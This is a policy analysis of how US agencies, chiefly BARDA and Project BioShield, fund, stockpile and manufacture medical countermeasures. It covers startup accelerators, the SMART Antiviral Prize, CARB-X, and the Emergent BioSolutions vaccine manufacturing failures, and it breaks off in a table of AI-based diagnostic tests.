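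The stockpile holds products worth $11.9 billion. If they lasted ten years on average (an assumption for illustration), replacing them would cost about $1.2 billion a year, more than the stockpile's annual budget. Longer shelf lives reduce that cost. The FDA can test older medicines and extend their expiration dates, and BARDA has paid for a freeze-dried version of the smallpox vaccine Jynneos that keeps better than the original. Neither measure can close the gap between replacement costs and the budget, and each product BARDA brings to approval can add another recurring cost.

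Possible repeat orders only modestly affect a company's decision to start development. In the worked example, a second purchase in year 12 that brought another $600 million in gross profit would add about $46 million to the project's value today. Repeat orders matter much more after approval, when the company has a factory and must decide whether to keep it open.

### Keeping suppliers in business

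For some threats, the government relies on very few companies. In 2007, Emergent BioSolutions of Maryland made the only licensed anthrax vaccine, and the US health and defense departments were its only large buyers. Cyfendus, the newer anthrax vaccine the government eventually got, also comes from Emergent.

The smallpox market is only a little broader. ASPR's plans cover two vaccines, two antiviral drugs and an antibody product for severe reactions to vaccination. Emergent makes the antibody product and acquired one of the vaccines, ACAM2000, in 2017 and one of the antivirals, Tembexa, in 2022. The other vaccine, Jynneos, comes from the Danish company Bavarian Nordic, and the other antiviral is SIGA's TPOXX.

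Relying on one company leaves the government in a weak position if that company raises its prices or has trouble at a factory, as Emergent did while making COVID-19 vaccines. Buying from an established supplier can also make it harder for a competitor to enter. The BioThrax bought as a stopgap reduced the need for VaxGen's vaccine and made the FDA less likely to authorize that vaccine for emergency use.

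ASPR defends repeat purchases as a way to keep production going when there is little or no commercial market. If the government stopped ordering a smallpox vaccine for several years, the manufacturer might close the production line and lose the staff who knew how to run it, and starting over would be slow and expensive. In 2007 GAO reported that developing a new vaccine could take 15 years and, by an FDA estimate, cost $500 million to $1.2 billion. Regular orders that keep a factory open can be good value by comparison, even if the stockpile does not urgently need the doses.

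This is a reasonable defense for a product the country could not quickly replace. But it makes almost any order easy to justify, because a supplier with no other customers can always say it will close without the order. Congress would need to know how much of each purchase meets a shortage and how much maintains a factory. ASPR's new performance measure for 2027 will not show this, since it counts purchases for either purpose together.

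Congress requires the health department to review the stockpile each year and, for each new purchase or replacement, to report whether the product has a commercial market, how fragile its supply chain is, and whether other spending could address the threat better. The U.S. Code also requires the department to give products the same consideration whether or not BARDA funded their development. In principle, this protects companies without BARDA funding, though few companies are likely to develop a smallpox drug without government money.

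BARDA could also pay for a second supplier. It plans to support two vaccine candidates each for Marburg and Sudan viruses, which gives it a fallback if one fails. Keeping two suppliers after approval costs more than keeping one, because each needs enough orders to stay in business. For smallpox, a second antiviral that works differently may be worth the extra cost, since the virus could become resistant to the first.

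### Threats that are not on the list

In its analysis, PHEMCE ranks emerging respiratory diseases and antimicrobial resistance as the highest priorities, but BioShield can buy products only for threats with a material threat determination. Pandemic influenza has a separate budget. For other emerging diseases, ASPR says BARDA's current funding does not allow it to buy products or support other late-stage work. BARDA can help only indirectly, through its work on listed threats, influenza, or products and technologies that are useful against many agents.

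Nipah virus causes severe, often fatal outbreaks and can spread between people. NIH is supporting antibodies and a vaccine against it, and the vaccine has shown promise in preclinical tests. A smallpox vaccine at the same stage could move on to BARDA and then to a BioShield purchase, but a Nipah vaccine has no such buyer. A company deciding whether to develop it further therefore faces much the same lack of a market that BioShield was meant to fix.

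The list is somewhat flexible. ASPR plans to use BioShield money for products against Sudan virus, a close relative of the Ebola virus that the existing vaccine targets. A drug can also qualify through one listed threat and then prove useful against others. The U.S. Code (2010) requires an eligible product to have a use against a listed agent, but that need not be its only use. A company with a broad-spectrum antiviral therefore has good reason to test it against smallpox or Ebola, even if it expects the drug to be most useful against something else.

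Homeland Security can also add to the list. By October 2007 it had assessed 13 agents as possible material threats, and it now lists 17 threats. But it must first know that an agent exists, or at least have a specific reason to expect it. A pathogen newly designed, perhaps with the help of AI, would not be on the list until officials identified it. ASPR would then still need to set a requirement and find a company to develop a product.

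Existing products might help if the attacker had modified a familiar pathogen. For example, an antibiotic that works on resistant bacteria might still treat an altered strain of plague. Treatments that target injuries to the body could help whatever the cause, and BARDA already takes this approach to radiation and burns. Protection is weakest against a new virus that spreads easily and is unlike anything the stockpile was built for.

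Congress has given BARDA a program for this case, named after "Disease X", the World Health Organization's placeholder for an unknown disease that could cause a serious epidemic. It has three pillars:

- Vaccines, drugs and tests that work against more than one pathogen.
- Platforms, meaning technologies that developers can quickly adapt to a new threat.
- US manufacturing that can keep existing products available and switch to new ones.

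The approach makes sense because developers can do much of the work before anyone knows what the next disease will be. But the program received only $10 million in fiscal year 2026, a little over 1 percent of BioShield's funding and one-thirtieth of the development cost of the hypothetical vaccine in the worked example. ASPR's 2027 request includes no money for the program. BARDA would still fund some of the same work under the request, including broad-spectrum antivirals, adaptable vaccine platforms and tests for unknown pathogens, but BARDA's overall budget for advanced development would also fall.

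BARDA's work on unknown threats, including Disease X, comes with no guaranteed purchase. A purchase contract is hard to write for a disease nobody has seen, because the government cannot specify how many doses it will need or what the product must do. The government could instead pay a manufacturer a yearly fee to keep a factory available, with a bonus if it can produce a trial vaccine against a surprise pathogen within, say, 60 days. The government can already reserve factory capacity, and ASPR's multiyear plan includes yearly production runs to test how quickly adaptable platforms can respond. The fee would give a company with adaptable vaccine technology some of the steady income that BioShield offers the maker of a smallpox vaccine.

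## DRIVe, accelerator hubs, venture investment and prizes

BARDA's main development contracts suit companies with fairly mature products. But many ideas for countermeasures come from university laboratories and startups that have little more than early data. For them, BARDA offers a short application for early work, startup accelerators and prize competitions. It also invests in companies through a nonprofit and helps finance an international program for new antibiotics.

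BARDA hopes that some of this work will also hold down the cost of the stockpile. According to ASPR's 2027 budget request, BARDA's approach to radiation and burns is to treat the injury rather than its cause, and BARDA is using prizes, accelerators and venture investment to extend that approach to biological threats. Hospitals may also buy such treatments.

### DRIVe and its short application

Most of these programs belong to BARDA's Division of Research, Innovation and Ventures (DRIVe). DRIVe launched in 2018 with a focus on sensors and systems based on artificial intelligence, according to ExecutiveGov, a news site about federal contracting. A release from the health department, HHS (2019), describes two of DRIVe's first programs. One funded technology to detect illness before people know they are sick. The other aimed to reduce deaths and costs from sepsis, the body's life-threatening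 reaction to an infection.

Startups apply to DRIVe through the Easy Broad Agency Announcement, which is simpler than BARDA's main invitation. According to Granted AI, a service that lists grants, the company first sends an inquiry about its technology, then an abstract of at most 2,000 words covering the tasks, staff and costs, and finally a full application through BARDA's online portal. A short abstract helps a company with five employees, where the scientist who would write a long proposal is probably also running the experiments.

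The division's interests have widened since 2018. BARDA's *Amendment 001 Issuance for Easy Broad Agency Announcement* added nine research areas, including home testing, digital countermeasures, "Vaccines on Demand" and host-response diagnostics, which measure the patient's immune response rather than detecting the pathogen.

The announcement is still open. BARDA (2022) set a closing date of October 18, 2027, and ASPR's *Business Center* still lists it. However, BARDA opens, pauses and closes individual research areas by amendment, according to the contracting site G2Xchange. A startup's field may therefore be closed even while the announcement is open.

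### Five hubs for startups

An accelerator gives young companies training, contacts and sometimes a little money, usually over a few months. DRIVe began with eight regional accelerators, and by 2019 one in three of the innovators it worked with had come through them. By 2021 DRIVe had 13 accelerators and was working with 37 companies under federal contracts.

BARDA has since organized the network into five hubs, each with its own field. AUTM, an association for people who commercialize university research, lists them with the organizations that lead them:

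| Field | Hub | Lead organization |
|---|---|---|
| Therapeutics and vaccines | VITAL | Start2 Group |
| Diagnostics and medical devices | I-CREATE | University Lab Partners |
| Enabling technologies | VANGUARD | BioTools Innovator |
| Digital health | Paratus | MATTER |
| Children and other special populations | SPARK | Children's National Hospital |

The diagnostics hub had no operator in spring 2026, when BARDA (2026) advertised for an organization to run its next version. BARDA wanted an operator that could coach companies, choose and fund some of them, and test their products. It would also have to build a system for funding and testing new products quickly in an emergency. The hub's work includes tests that can detect a pathogen nobody has specified in advance, especially tests for use in clinics and homes.

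VANGUARD is the hub for research and manufacturing tools, including AI. According to Granted AI's *BARDA BioTools Innovator VANGUARD 2026 Accelerator Track*, VANGUARD accepts tools that find drug targets, design drug molecules, read pathology images, or predict when factory equipment will need maintenance. It takes up to ten companies a year for a four-month program and gives each between $50,000 and $200,000 for technical work. These awards total at most $2 million a year, about 0.2 percent of BARDA's 2026 budget for advanced research and development.

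SPARK offers even less cash. Companies that complete its program can compete for a share of a pool of up to $50,000, according to CIMIT's *Apply Now for the SPARK Accelerator Program*, and BARDA does not guarantee any later funding. The whole pool is less than a year's pay for one laboratory scientist, so companies must get most of the benefit from advice and introductions, for example by learning early what evidence the FDA will want.

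ASPR reports that the five hubs "interacted with" more than 1,000 startups in 2025 and supported more than 60 with funding and other help. An interaction could be a single conversation. Neither figure measures how many of the companies later won a larger contract, raised private money or submitted a product to the FDA.

### The SMART Antiviral Prize

VITAL also runs the $150 million SMART Antiviral Prize. The competition covers two virus families, Flaviviridae and Togaviridae, which include the dengue, Zika, West Nile and chikungunya viruses. The FDA has not approved a broad-spectrum antiviral for either family. ASPR's *BARDA Launches $100 Million Prize Competition to Spur Innovation* (2026) announced the prize on February 3 and invited AI experts, chemists and virologists to take part. Health Tech World's *BARDA funds US$100m antiviral prize with Start2* (2025) reported that entrants may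 use AI to discover or design their drugs.

The competition covers the work between an idea and the first trial in people:

- **Concept Stage:** The team submits a plan for finding or improving a drug and does not need extensive data. Judges rank the plans and invite about 15 teams to present theirs by video.
- **Stage 1, hit-to-lead:** The team must find at least one group of related chemicals that reliably blocks the viruses in cells. It also needs early data on safety and on how the body absorbs and breaks down the chemicals.
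- **Stage 2, lead optimization:** The team improves the best compound, shows that it works in infected animals and chooses a candidate for human trials.
- **Stage 3, preparation for trials:** The team completes the safety and manufacturing work that the FDA requires before a company can give a new drug to people.

Apadula's *The SMART Antiviral Prize* describes the original $100 million design, in which BARDA planned up to eight concept prizes of $2.5 million and six Stage 1 prizes of $6 million. When BARDA expanded the competition in August, it chose nine concept winners, and ASPR (2026) said Stage 1 would pay up to $52.5 million. That matches the seven prizes of $7.5 million listed in Granted AI's *SMART Antiviral Prize*, which covers the updated rules. The first two stages would then cost up to $75 million, leaving half of the expanded total for the last two.

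Seven of the nine winners are universities, hospitals or research institutes. The other two are the biotechnology company Neomorph and Shionogi, the established drugmaker that also has the cefiderocol contract. So far, the prize has brought in academic chemistry groups more than small companies. An academic team will probably need to find a company to take over its compound before large human trials.

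Teams can win a Concept Stage prize with a promising plan, but they need results to win in Stage 1. They can submit data during a window that BARDA expects to open in early 2027, and reviewers will consider the submissions in order of arrival. Teams that reach the higher of two levels of success, "optimal", win prizes as soon as reviewers have validated their data, until the money runs out. Teams that reach only the lower level, "essential", must wait until the window closes and share whatever prizes remain. The rules reserve three of the seven prizes for concept winners, and teams that skipped the Concept Stage can compete for the others.

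Teams carry the risk of failure. Suppose the Stage 1 work costs $5 million and a team has a 40 percent chance of meeting the criteria. If it does, there is a 75 percent chance that a $7.5 million prize is still available. The expected prize is 0.40 × 0.75 × $7.5 million, or $2.25 million, which is less than half the cost. A team without a concept prize would enter only if it had another reason to do the work, such as a grant or a drug it hoped to sell.

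For a concept winner, the first $2.5 million covers half the cost. If the chance that a prize is available rises to 90 percent because of the reserved places, the expected prize is $2.7 million, slightly more than the remaining $2.5 million the team has to find. If the work fails, BARDA and the team each lose $2.5 million. A team can also succeed and not win a Stage 1 prize, because there are fewer of these prizes than concept winners.

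Paying the teams that finish first encourages speed, which is useful in preparing for an outbreak, but it could also encourage a team to submit the compound it can develop fastest when a slower one might have made a better drug. The higher standard for optimal submissions reduces that problem. The draft goals for the finished drug are also demanding. It should produce half of its maximum effect at a concentration of one micromolar or less against every virus in a set panel. An ideal drug would be ten times as potent and would still work if started five days after symptoms began.

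The prize ends when a drug is ready for its first human trial. The winners will then need a BARDA contract, a private investor or a large drug company to pay for trials. Project BioShield cannot buy a drug that treats only dengue or Zika, because neither is on Homeland Security's list of threats. A dengue drug may still have a commercial market in countries where the disease is common.

### Investing through a nonprofit

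BARDA Ventures invests in companies through a nonprofit partner, which buys shares with BARDA's money. The 21st Century Cures Act allowed the health department to use venture capital methods, and BARDA Ventures was the department's first program to do so, according to Virginia Bio's *BARDA seeks nonprofit partner for BARDA Ventures*.

BARDA chose the Global Health Investment Corporation (GHIC) as its venture capital partner in 2021. UTMB's *HHS launches first venture capital partnership to develop transformative technologies* (2021) reports that BARDA intended to provide at least $50 million over five years and possibly as much as $500 million over ten. GHIC agreed to match every dollar from BARDA with at least one from other investors, according to BioCentury's *BARDA is venturing into global health security*.

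In an August 2026 presentation, Global Health Investment Corporation (GHIC, 2026) put total commitments to the resulting Global Health Security Fund at $353 million. If the matching rule applies to the whole fund, BARDA's share is at most $176.5 million. GHIC reinvests any proceeds from BARDA's share. As a hypothetical example, if BARDA's money bought $10 million of shares in a company and a larger firm later bought those shares for $30 million, GHIC could invest the $30 million in other companies. An ordinary development contract would have returned nothing. However, many startups fail, and BARDA's money is lost when they do.

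The need for a return limits what the fund can support. GHIC looks for companies with a commercial product and a way for investors to sell their shares later, so a company whose only product was a smallpox antiviral would be a poor fit. GHIC acknowledges that work with no commercial market must be supported by grants, and for this it has a smaller, separate program with BARDA, the Frontier Fund, which provides $20 million over four years for early research without taking shares.

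BARDA's money may make the most difference in what GHIC calls "nudge" investments, where GHIC backs a company with a promising commercial technology and encourages it to add a use in health security. For example, a firm that makes rapid tests for hospitals might add one for anthrax. The firm would probably have developed its hospital tests anyway, but it might never have developed the anthrax test without the investment.

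It is too early to judge the fund by its approved products. GHIC announced the fund's launch in May 2026, five years after its agreement with BARDA, according to Sachs-Wetstone (2026) in *Research Roundup*. GHIC reports 16 approved products from an older fund, which it launched with the Gates Foundation in 2012, but these should not count as results of BARDA Ventures.

### CARB-X and the early antibiotic pipeline

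The Combating Antibiotic-Resistant Bacteria Biopharmaceutical Accelerator (CARB-X) has supported early work on antibiotics, vaccines and diagnostics since 2016. Boston University runs it with money from BARDA, several other governments, and foundations such as Wellcome. Developers apply through public funding calls and must pay part of the cost (Alm, 2025, *Accelerating global antibacterial innovation to combating AMR*). By April 2025, CARB-X had received 1,733 expressions of interest and supported 114 projects.

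By July 2026, CARB-X had supported 123 projects (CARB-X, 2026). Of these, 28 (about 23 percent) had entered or completed clinical trials, and 17 were still in clinical development. Three products had reached the market, and all three are diagnostics, according to the CARB-X website, so the program has not yet produced a marketed antibiotic or vaccine. In November 2026, a Salmonella vaccine became the first vaccine supported by CARB-X to reach a Phase 2 trial.

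The lack of an antibiotic after ten years is not surprising. CARB-X's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) estimates that producing six important new treatments takes about 200 preclinical projects, 30 first trials in people, and 15 to 20 years. At that rate, one in five drugs that enter human trials will become such a treatment.

An independent evaluation by Conti and colleagues, published in June 2026, provides better evidence than the project counts because it compared projects that CARB-X funded with unfunded projects of similar quality. CARB-X support was associated with 4.68 times the odds of advancing in clinical development, according to AMR.Solutions' *CARB-X 2nd 2026 application call* (2026). BARDA's approval count has no such comparison group.

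CARB-X announced that its projects were five times more likely to reach the clinic, but that overstates the result because the underlying figure, 4.68, is a ratio of odds rather than probabilities. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10 percent of similar unfunded projects reached the clinic, their odds would be 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 4.68 gives funded projects a probability of about 34 percent, which is 3.4 times as high. If 30 percent of unfunded projects reached the clinic, the figure for funded projects would be about 67 percent, or 2.2 times as high, which would still be a large improvement.

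The finding depends on how well the researchers matched the two groups. It also concerns the outcome that CARB-X money most directly pays for, because a funded team can afford the studies it needs before a first human trial. Funded projects and companies also appeared more likely to keep operating and to have patent activity, but these differences were smaller and not statistically significant. It is not yet known whether the early advantage of CARB-X projects lasts until approval.

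BARDA has invested more than $2.7 billion in antimicrobial products since 2010. Among the products BARDA has supported, the FDA has approved six new antibiotics and cleared ten diagnostics. But BARDA also funds late-stage trials, so these totals do not measure what its early-stage funding achieved.

### From first award to FDA decision

Three companies in the CARB-X portfolio show how hard it is to assign credit for a product.

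Visby Medical makes a test for chlamydia, gonorrhea and trichomoniasis that gives results in 30 minutes. In 2025 the FDA cleared it for women to use at home, the first home test for all three infections. CARB-X has given Visby $5.7 million since 2023. The money first paid for research into whether the technology would work with urine, which led to a men's test that is still in clinical validation. CARB-X also paid for work on detecting antibiotic resistance, but its funding was not for developing the women's test. CARB-X can therefore take some credit for the men's test if the FDA clears it, but much less for the women's test already on sale.

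Day Zero Diagnostics received $22.8 million between 2020 and 2025. Its technology reads the DNA of bacteria taken directly from a patient's blood, so doctors can identify the species and its antibiotic resistance within hours instead of days. CARB-X helped move the test from feasibility into development. The French diagnostics company bioMérieux then acquired the technology. The public investment has not yet produced an FDA-cleared test, but it may have sustained the technology's development until a company with more resources could buy it.

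Peptilogics is developing a drug for infections around artificial joints, which are difficult to cure because bacteria can survive on the implant. CARB-X gave the company $13.2 million from 2020 to 2024. Peptilogics has since raised $78 million in a single round and is using the money for a late-stage trial. The investors include the AMR Action Fund, which invests in treatments for resistant infections. The CARB-X award was about one-sixth as large, but it came earlier, when the drug was riskier and investors had less evidence to go on. If the FDA approves the drug, CARB-X will have helped it reach the later stages of development, where private investors paid for much of the work.

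BARDA deserves only part of the credit in each case, because CARB-X has other funders. In a CARB-X survey, 60 percent of the developers who responded said its support had given them access to other capital. This may overstate the effect, because companies have little reason to play down the value of funding they receive, and some would have found investors anyway.

The accelerator hubs meet far more startups than they support, so BARDA could test the hubs' effect by tracking both the companies selected and those that narrowly missed selection. Conti and colleagues tested the effect of CARB-X this way.

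## Manufacturing partnerships and emergency capacity

Until a vaccine is made in quantity, it protects only the trial volunteers who received it. During the 2009 H1N1 influenza pandemic, manufacturers produced an effective vaccine, but most Americans could not get it before the virus had spread through the population. After a review in 2010, the Department of Health and Human Services decided to pay for factories that could respond faster.

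GAO's 2023 audit *Public Health Preparedness* separates manufacturing capacity, meaning buildings and equipment, from capability, meaning trained workers, reliable materials and a quality system that catches mistakes. FDA's current good manufacturing practice rules require a plant to show, over many production rounds, that it can make a product to the same standard each time. The government can fund a new building in a few years, but workers learn to run it reliably only by making products there.

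### The centers of 2012

In 2012 BARDA signed contracts for three Centers for Innovation in Advanced Development and Manufacturing. Each partner shared the cost of building or refitting its site and training workers.

| Center | Government's share | Partner's share |
|---|---|---|
| Emergent BioSolutions, Baltimore | $137 million | $62 million |
| Novartis (later CSL Seqirus), Holly Springs, North Carolina | $90 million | $31 million |
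| Texas A&M University System, College Station | $177 million | $112 million |

The government paid about two-thirds of the total. It had also awarded Novartis about $487 million in 2009 toward the original Holly Springs plant.

In return, the centers had to be able to deliver at least 50 million finished doses of vaccine within four months of an influenza pandemic. They would also train workers for the industry and help other BARDA-funded companies make their products. Between emergencies they could take on commercial work, as long as they gave up their influenza capacity when the government asked. Commercial customers would cover much of the cost of keeping the plants running.

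The centers attracted few customers. In 2018 a joint team from BARDA and the Defense Department found that two of the three were using none of their available capacity and the third was using 7 percent. Drug companies feared that the government would push them out in an emergency. They also worried about delays, because the centers had no record of making FDA-approved countermeasures.

BARDA's own orders covered little of the cost of keeping the centers ready. Before COVID-19 it placed six orders worth $33 million in total, mostly for small batches such as those used in clinical trials. That averaged about $4 million a year, while officials from BARDA and one center told GAO that keeping a single facility ready costs $30 million to $60 million a year. BARDA avoided officially declaring centers ready to help other developers because it could not afford the fees it would then have owed the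 centers. It tried to get money for this purpose, but the health department left it out of its budgets for 2018 to 2020.

The lack of work also made problems harder to spot. BARDA officials said they could not properly assess an idle plant, so their audits and visits were more limited when a center had no order. CSL Seqirus, which never received an order, left the program in 2018.

### The failure in Baltimore

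On May 24, 2020, Emergent won a $628 million contract from BARDA to keep manufacturing capacity reserved and ready for COVID-19 vaccines. At the Trump administration's recommendation, Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca then hired Emergent to make their vaccines, for $482 million and $174 million respectively.

Officials already had reason to doubt the Baltimore plant, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *The Coronavirus Vaccine Manufacturing Failures of Emergent BioSolutions* (2022). In April 2020 BARDA had found "substantial evidence" that the site was breaking manufacturing rules. FDA inspectors reported the same month that employees lacked training for their jobs and that the plant did too little to prevent contamination and mix-ups. In June the FDA told Emergent that it did not consider the plant ready for commercial work. Emergent's head of manufacturing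 privately agreed, writing that "room to improve" was "a huge understatement", but production began in late July.

Robert Kadlec, who led ASPR at the time, later said nobody had told him about the inspectors' findings before BARDA awarded the contract, according to the House Select Subcommittee on the Coronavirus Crisis' *Chairs Clyburn, Maloney Reveal that Quality Failures by Emergent BioSolutions* (2022).

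To expand quickly, Emergent relied on temporary workers, most of whom had little or no experience in drug manufacturing. That autumn, microbes contaminated several batches of AstraZeneca's vaccine. AstraZeneca sent its own specialists, who concluded that poor cleaning was partly to blame. In February 2021, about an hour before FDA inspectors toured the plant, Emergent employees removed tags that marked two containers of Johnson & Johnson's vaccine as having a possible quality problem. They put the tags back that evening. In March, tests showed that AstraZeneca's vaccine had contaminated a batch of Johnson & Johnson's, and production stopped from April to July.

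Quality problems in late 2020 and early 2021 ruined the equivalent of about 240 million doses of the Johnson & Johnson and AstraZeneca vaccines. Another 60 million AstraZeneca doses expired in quarantine. After Emergent restarted production, it made 15 more batches for Johnson & Johnson, each holding about 15 million doses. All of them failed, which destroyed another 225 million doses and brought the total loss to about 525 million. The FDA released about 180 million doses from the plant, so roughly one in four of the doses in these figures was usable.

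Sources differ on how much the government paid Emergent. The House subcommittee reported that the company received $330 million before the health department ended the contract in November 2021, which spared taxpayers another $320 million. GAO lists $506 million in spending on what appears to be the same order. Officials did not ask for the money back, partly because the FDA had released some of the doses. They ended the contract by mutual agreement to avoid a long legal fight.

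BARDA blames the centers' problems on years without regular work. Its officials told GAO that the centers had to create quality systems during the pandemic, whereas a plant already in commercial production would have had them in place. Texas A&M's experience gives this explanation some support. BARDA paid $272 million to reserve capacity there, and its auditors found inconsistent record-keeping and other quality problems at the university's main subcontractor. None of the centers could reliably make vaccine for the whole population, which was the program's goal.

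But a lack of practice does not explain everything that went wrong at Emergent. The head of manufacturing wrote that he had been warning senior executives about quality "for a few years", and removing tags before an inspection is not a mistake caused by inexperience. The House findings come from Democratic staff investigating a contract awarded by a Republican administration, so readers may discount their account of who was to blame. The evidence about the plant is much harder to dismiss, because it includes Emergent's own emails, and regulators in Canada, South Africa and the European Union found in 2022 that the site still did not meet their standards.

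### Operation Warp Speed

Emergent's contract was part of Operation Warp Speed, which the health and defense departments launched in May 2020 to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. A company normally waits for good trial results before paying for large-scale production. Under Warp Speed, the government paid for trials, factory space and doses at the same time, accepting that some of the money would go to vaccines that failed. This removed much of the wait between a successful trial and the first deliveries.

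The government also spread its money across three vaccine technologies, according to GAO. Messenger RNA (mRNA) vaccines carry instructions that the body's cells use to make a viral protein. Viral-vector vaccines deliver genetic instructions for the protein in a modified virus that cannot copy itself. Protein vaccines contain the viral protein itself and an adjuvant, an ingredient that strengthens the immune response. Only the protein approach had already produced a licensed vaccine.

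Suppose, with invented numbers, that each technology has a 60 percent chance of working against a new virus, and that each vaccine using a technology that works has a 70 percent chance of success. If the government backs six vaccines that all use one technology, the chance that at least one succeeds is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3⁶), or about 60 percent. If it backs two vaccines in each of three technologies, the chance of at least one success is 0.6 × (1 − 0.3²), or about 55 percent, for each pair and about 91 percent for all six. In both cases the government should expect three or four of its six vaccines to fail.

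According to GAO, federal departments committed $12.5 billion through other transaction agreements for COVID-19, including $8.9 billion to develop and manufacture vaccines. They bought additional doses through ordinary contracts.

The two most successful companies took different kinds of deals. Pfizer accepted pull funding, a $1.95 billion purchase contract for its first 100 million doses, with payment due only after the FDA authorized the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. Pfizer could afford to wait for the money. Moderna, a much smaller company with no product on the market, received up to $955 million from BARDA for development, as well as a contract of about $1.5 billion for 100 million doses.

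Both of these mRNA vaccines reached the public in December 2020, and Johnson & Johnson's viral-vector vaccine followed in early 2021. Many other countries used AstraZeneca's viral-vector vaccine, but it never received US authorization. Protein vaccines took the longest, although their technology had the best record before the pandemic. The first to gain US authorization, from Novavax, did so in July 2022.

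This range of investments also limited the damage from the shutdown of the Baltimore plant. The plant made only viral-vector vaccines, and when it shut down, Americans were already receiving mRNA vaccines made elsewhere. The loss was more serious for countries still short of vaccine.

BARDA also had to secure factory space. According to Citeline's *How BARDA Locked Up COVID-19 Vaccine Manufacturing Capacity For Operation Warp Speed*, the agency gave Emergent and Texas A&M contracts worth nearly $900 million without competition, saying that private companies would otherwise take the capacity first. Using the centers saved time, but their plants had almost no experience of large-scale production.

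The government also paid for less visible steps in production. One contract posted by HHS includes monthly payments to maintain or operate a vial-filling line and money to convert it for more output. Under another agreement posted by HHS, a supplier of vaccine production materials expanded its plants, and for a set term the government can use the added capacity in emergencies. A shortage of vials or of the liquid in which cells grow can stop vaccine production, just like a problem in the main plant.

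### The manufacturing consortium

BARDA replaced the centers with the Biopharmaceutical Manufacturing Preparedness Consortium, which formed in September 2023. It works much like the Rapid Response Partnership Vehicle and has the same manager, Advanced Technology International, but covers manufacturing. BARDA officials had hoped the flexible terms would attract large, established companies. Such companies would keep their staff in practice through ordinary commercial work, so BARDA would need to pay them less between emergencies.

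In 2022 BARDA described the goal of this effort as producing enough vaccine for the whole US population within 130 days of identifying a pandemic threat, and enough for the world within 200. Most of the consortium's known requests and awards since then have had little to do with vaccines. Its first awards went to projects making ingredients for essential medicines, according to ATI (2024). In BARDA's *Production of Drug Substances and Drug Products at Commercial Scale* (2026), the government offered about $200 million for US production of medicines or their ingredients, with a preference for antimicrobials and intravenous fluids. The plants should be able to make hundreds of millions of doses and compete commercially. Applicants must share the cost and have experience with scalable production.

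The consortium does fund some work on listed threats. Ginkgo Bioworks won an agreement worth up to $22.2 million to make antibodies against Ebola and Sudan viruses more cheaply in the United States, according to Pharmaceutical Outsourcing's *Ginkgo Bioworks Awarded Project Agreement through BARDA's BioMaP-Consortium*.

ASPR's 2027 budget request continues the shift toward common medicines. ASPR seeks $327 million for its industrial-base program, up from $2.4 million in 2026 (both figures exclude staff costs). Much of the increase would support a reserve of active pharmaceutical ingredients, the substances that make medicines work. The reserve opened in December 2025. ASPR says more than 95 percent of the generic drugs Americans use come from two foreign sources, so a trade dispute or a factory closure abroad could quickly cause shortages.

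In *Ensuring American Pharmaceutical Supply Chain Resilience through Vendor Managed Inventory (VMI) Capabilities* (2026), BARDA seeks companies that can turn a reserve of ingredients into pills and injections within ten days of notice. They must also use and replace the ingredients regularly so that the stock stays fresh. In return for federal money, a company must change its bylaws to give the government priority access to this capacity in health emergencies for ten years after the project ends. It must also serve the US market before exporting and cannot use the federally funded assets as collateral for loans. These terms protect the government if the company is sold, but they make it harder for the company to borrow.

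Moving production to the United States still leaves supplies vulnerable to a disaster at a single plant. In 2024 Hurricane Helene damaged a North Carolina plant that supplied much of the country's intravenous fluid, and ASPR helped arrange 98 flights to bring in 13.9 million units from abroad. A second production line in the same building would offer little protection against a flood. ASPR (2026) is now mapping US plants and asking manufacturers where they would continue production if a site closed.

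A lack of money remains the consortium's main weakness. In 2023 it had no dedicated funding, and an official at one of the old centers told GAO that without regular orders the consortium would be an "on-paper" exercise. BARDA also had only half the contracting staff it needed. GAO asked BARDA for a systematic way to track such risks, and closed the recommendation after BARDA supplied documents in 2025 and 2026 showing that it now has a process for managing them. Only an emergency or a realistic exercise could show whether the plants are ready. The $327 million request would give ASPR much more to spend on manufacturing, though mainly on common medicines.

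### Retainers and regular production

The three arrangements handled the same problems in different ways:

| | Centers | Warp Speed | Consortium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Idle capacity | Partners could seek commercial work but found little | The government paid to keep space free | Companies sell ordinary medicines and give the government priority in an emergency |
| Quality control | Limited checks when a plant had no product | Frequent audits and help on site, but production began before plants had fixed known problems | FDA rules apply, and some requests require manufacturing experience |
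| Choice of products | Pandemic flu vaccine, plus small orders for other threats | Several kinds of vaccine for one disease | Mostly common medicines and their ingredients |

A retainer is a regular fee for keeping capacity available. It gives the government first claim on a plant, but the staff may still get little practice. BARDA never paid the centers the $30 million to $60 million a year that each would have needed to stay ready, so their record does not prove that retainers fail, though it is sometimes cited as proof. At that rate, keeping two centers ready for eight years would have cost $480 million to $960 million. BARDA spent $779 million to reserve the same two sites in 2020 and 2021 and still did not get reliable plants.

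The best argument for regular production comes from influenza. BARDA has contracts with companies that make seasonal flu vaccine every year, so to make a pandemic vaccine they would mostly need to change the strain and produce more. ASPR reports that they could produce 660 million doses of antigen, the part of the vaccine that trains the immune system, within six months of receiving a suitable virus. That is nearly two doses for every American.

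The 660 million figure is a measure of capacity, and the companies have not had to produce that much. In fiscal year 2025 the program made two bulk lots of vaccine against strains that might cause a pandemic. The adjuvant stockpile held 162 million doses, enough for about a quarter of the antigen, and ASPR's target for 2027 is only 100 million.

Commercial work helps most when the everyday product resembles the emergency one. Filling bags of intravenous fluid keeps a plant's staff practiced in sterile work, but it doesn't teach them to grow a vaccine virus or make mRNA. One center's representative told GAO that a plant cannot easily switch from one technology to another. A busy plant would also have to put off existing customers, and hospitals would still need its usual products, such as antibiotics, during a pandemic.

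Regular commercial production is therefore the better choice for influenza vaccines, antibiotics and other products with a steady market. The consortium's current plans suit these products well, but would help much less against a new virus that required an unfamiliar vaccine. To prepare for such a virus, the government would probably have to pay a retainer and order regular practice batches, especially since the health department has canceled mRNA vaccine projects that might have kept some manufacturers in practice.

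BARDA could make part of a retainer fee depend on batches passing the FDA's quality tests. Emergent's contract required it to follow manufacturing rules, but the government kept paying until April 2021. By then, a third of the commercial batches Emergent had made for AstraZeneca had failed.

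## AI-enabled countermeasures: what BARDA and other funders support

BARDA has supported three companies that sell AI-based blood tests for patients with infections. All three tests measure how the patient's body responds, so doctors could use them before anyone has identified the pathogen. BARDA's work on AI for drugs is at a much earlier stage.

| Stage | Project | What the AI does |
|---|---|---|
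| On the market | QScout RLD, from Ad Astra Diagnostics | Counts white blood cells |
| On the market | TriVerity, from Inflammatix | Estimates the risk of bacterial infection, viral infection and severe illness |
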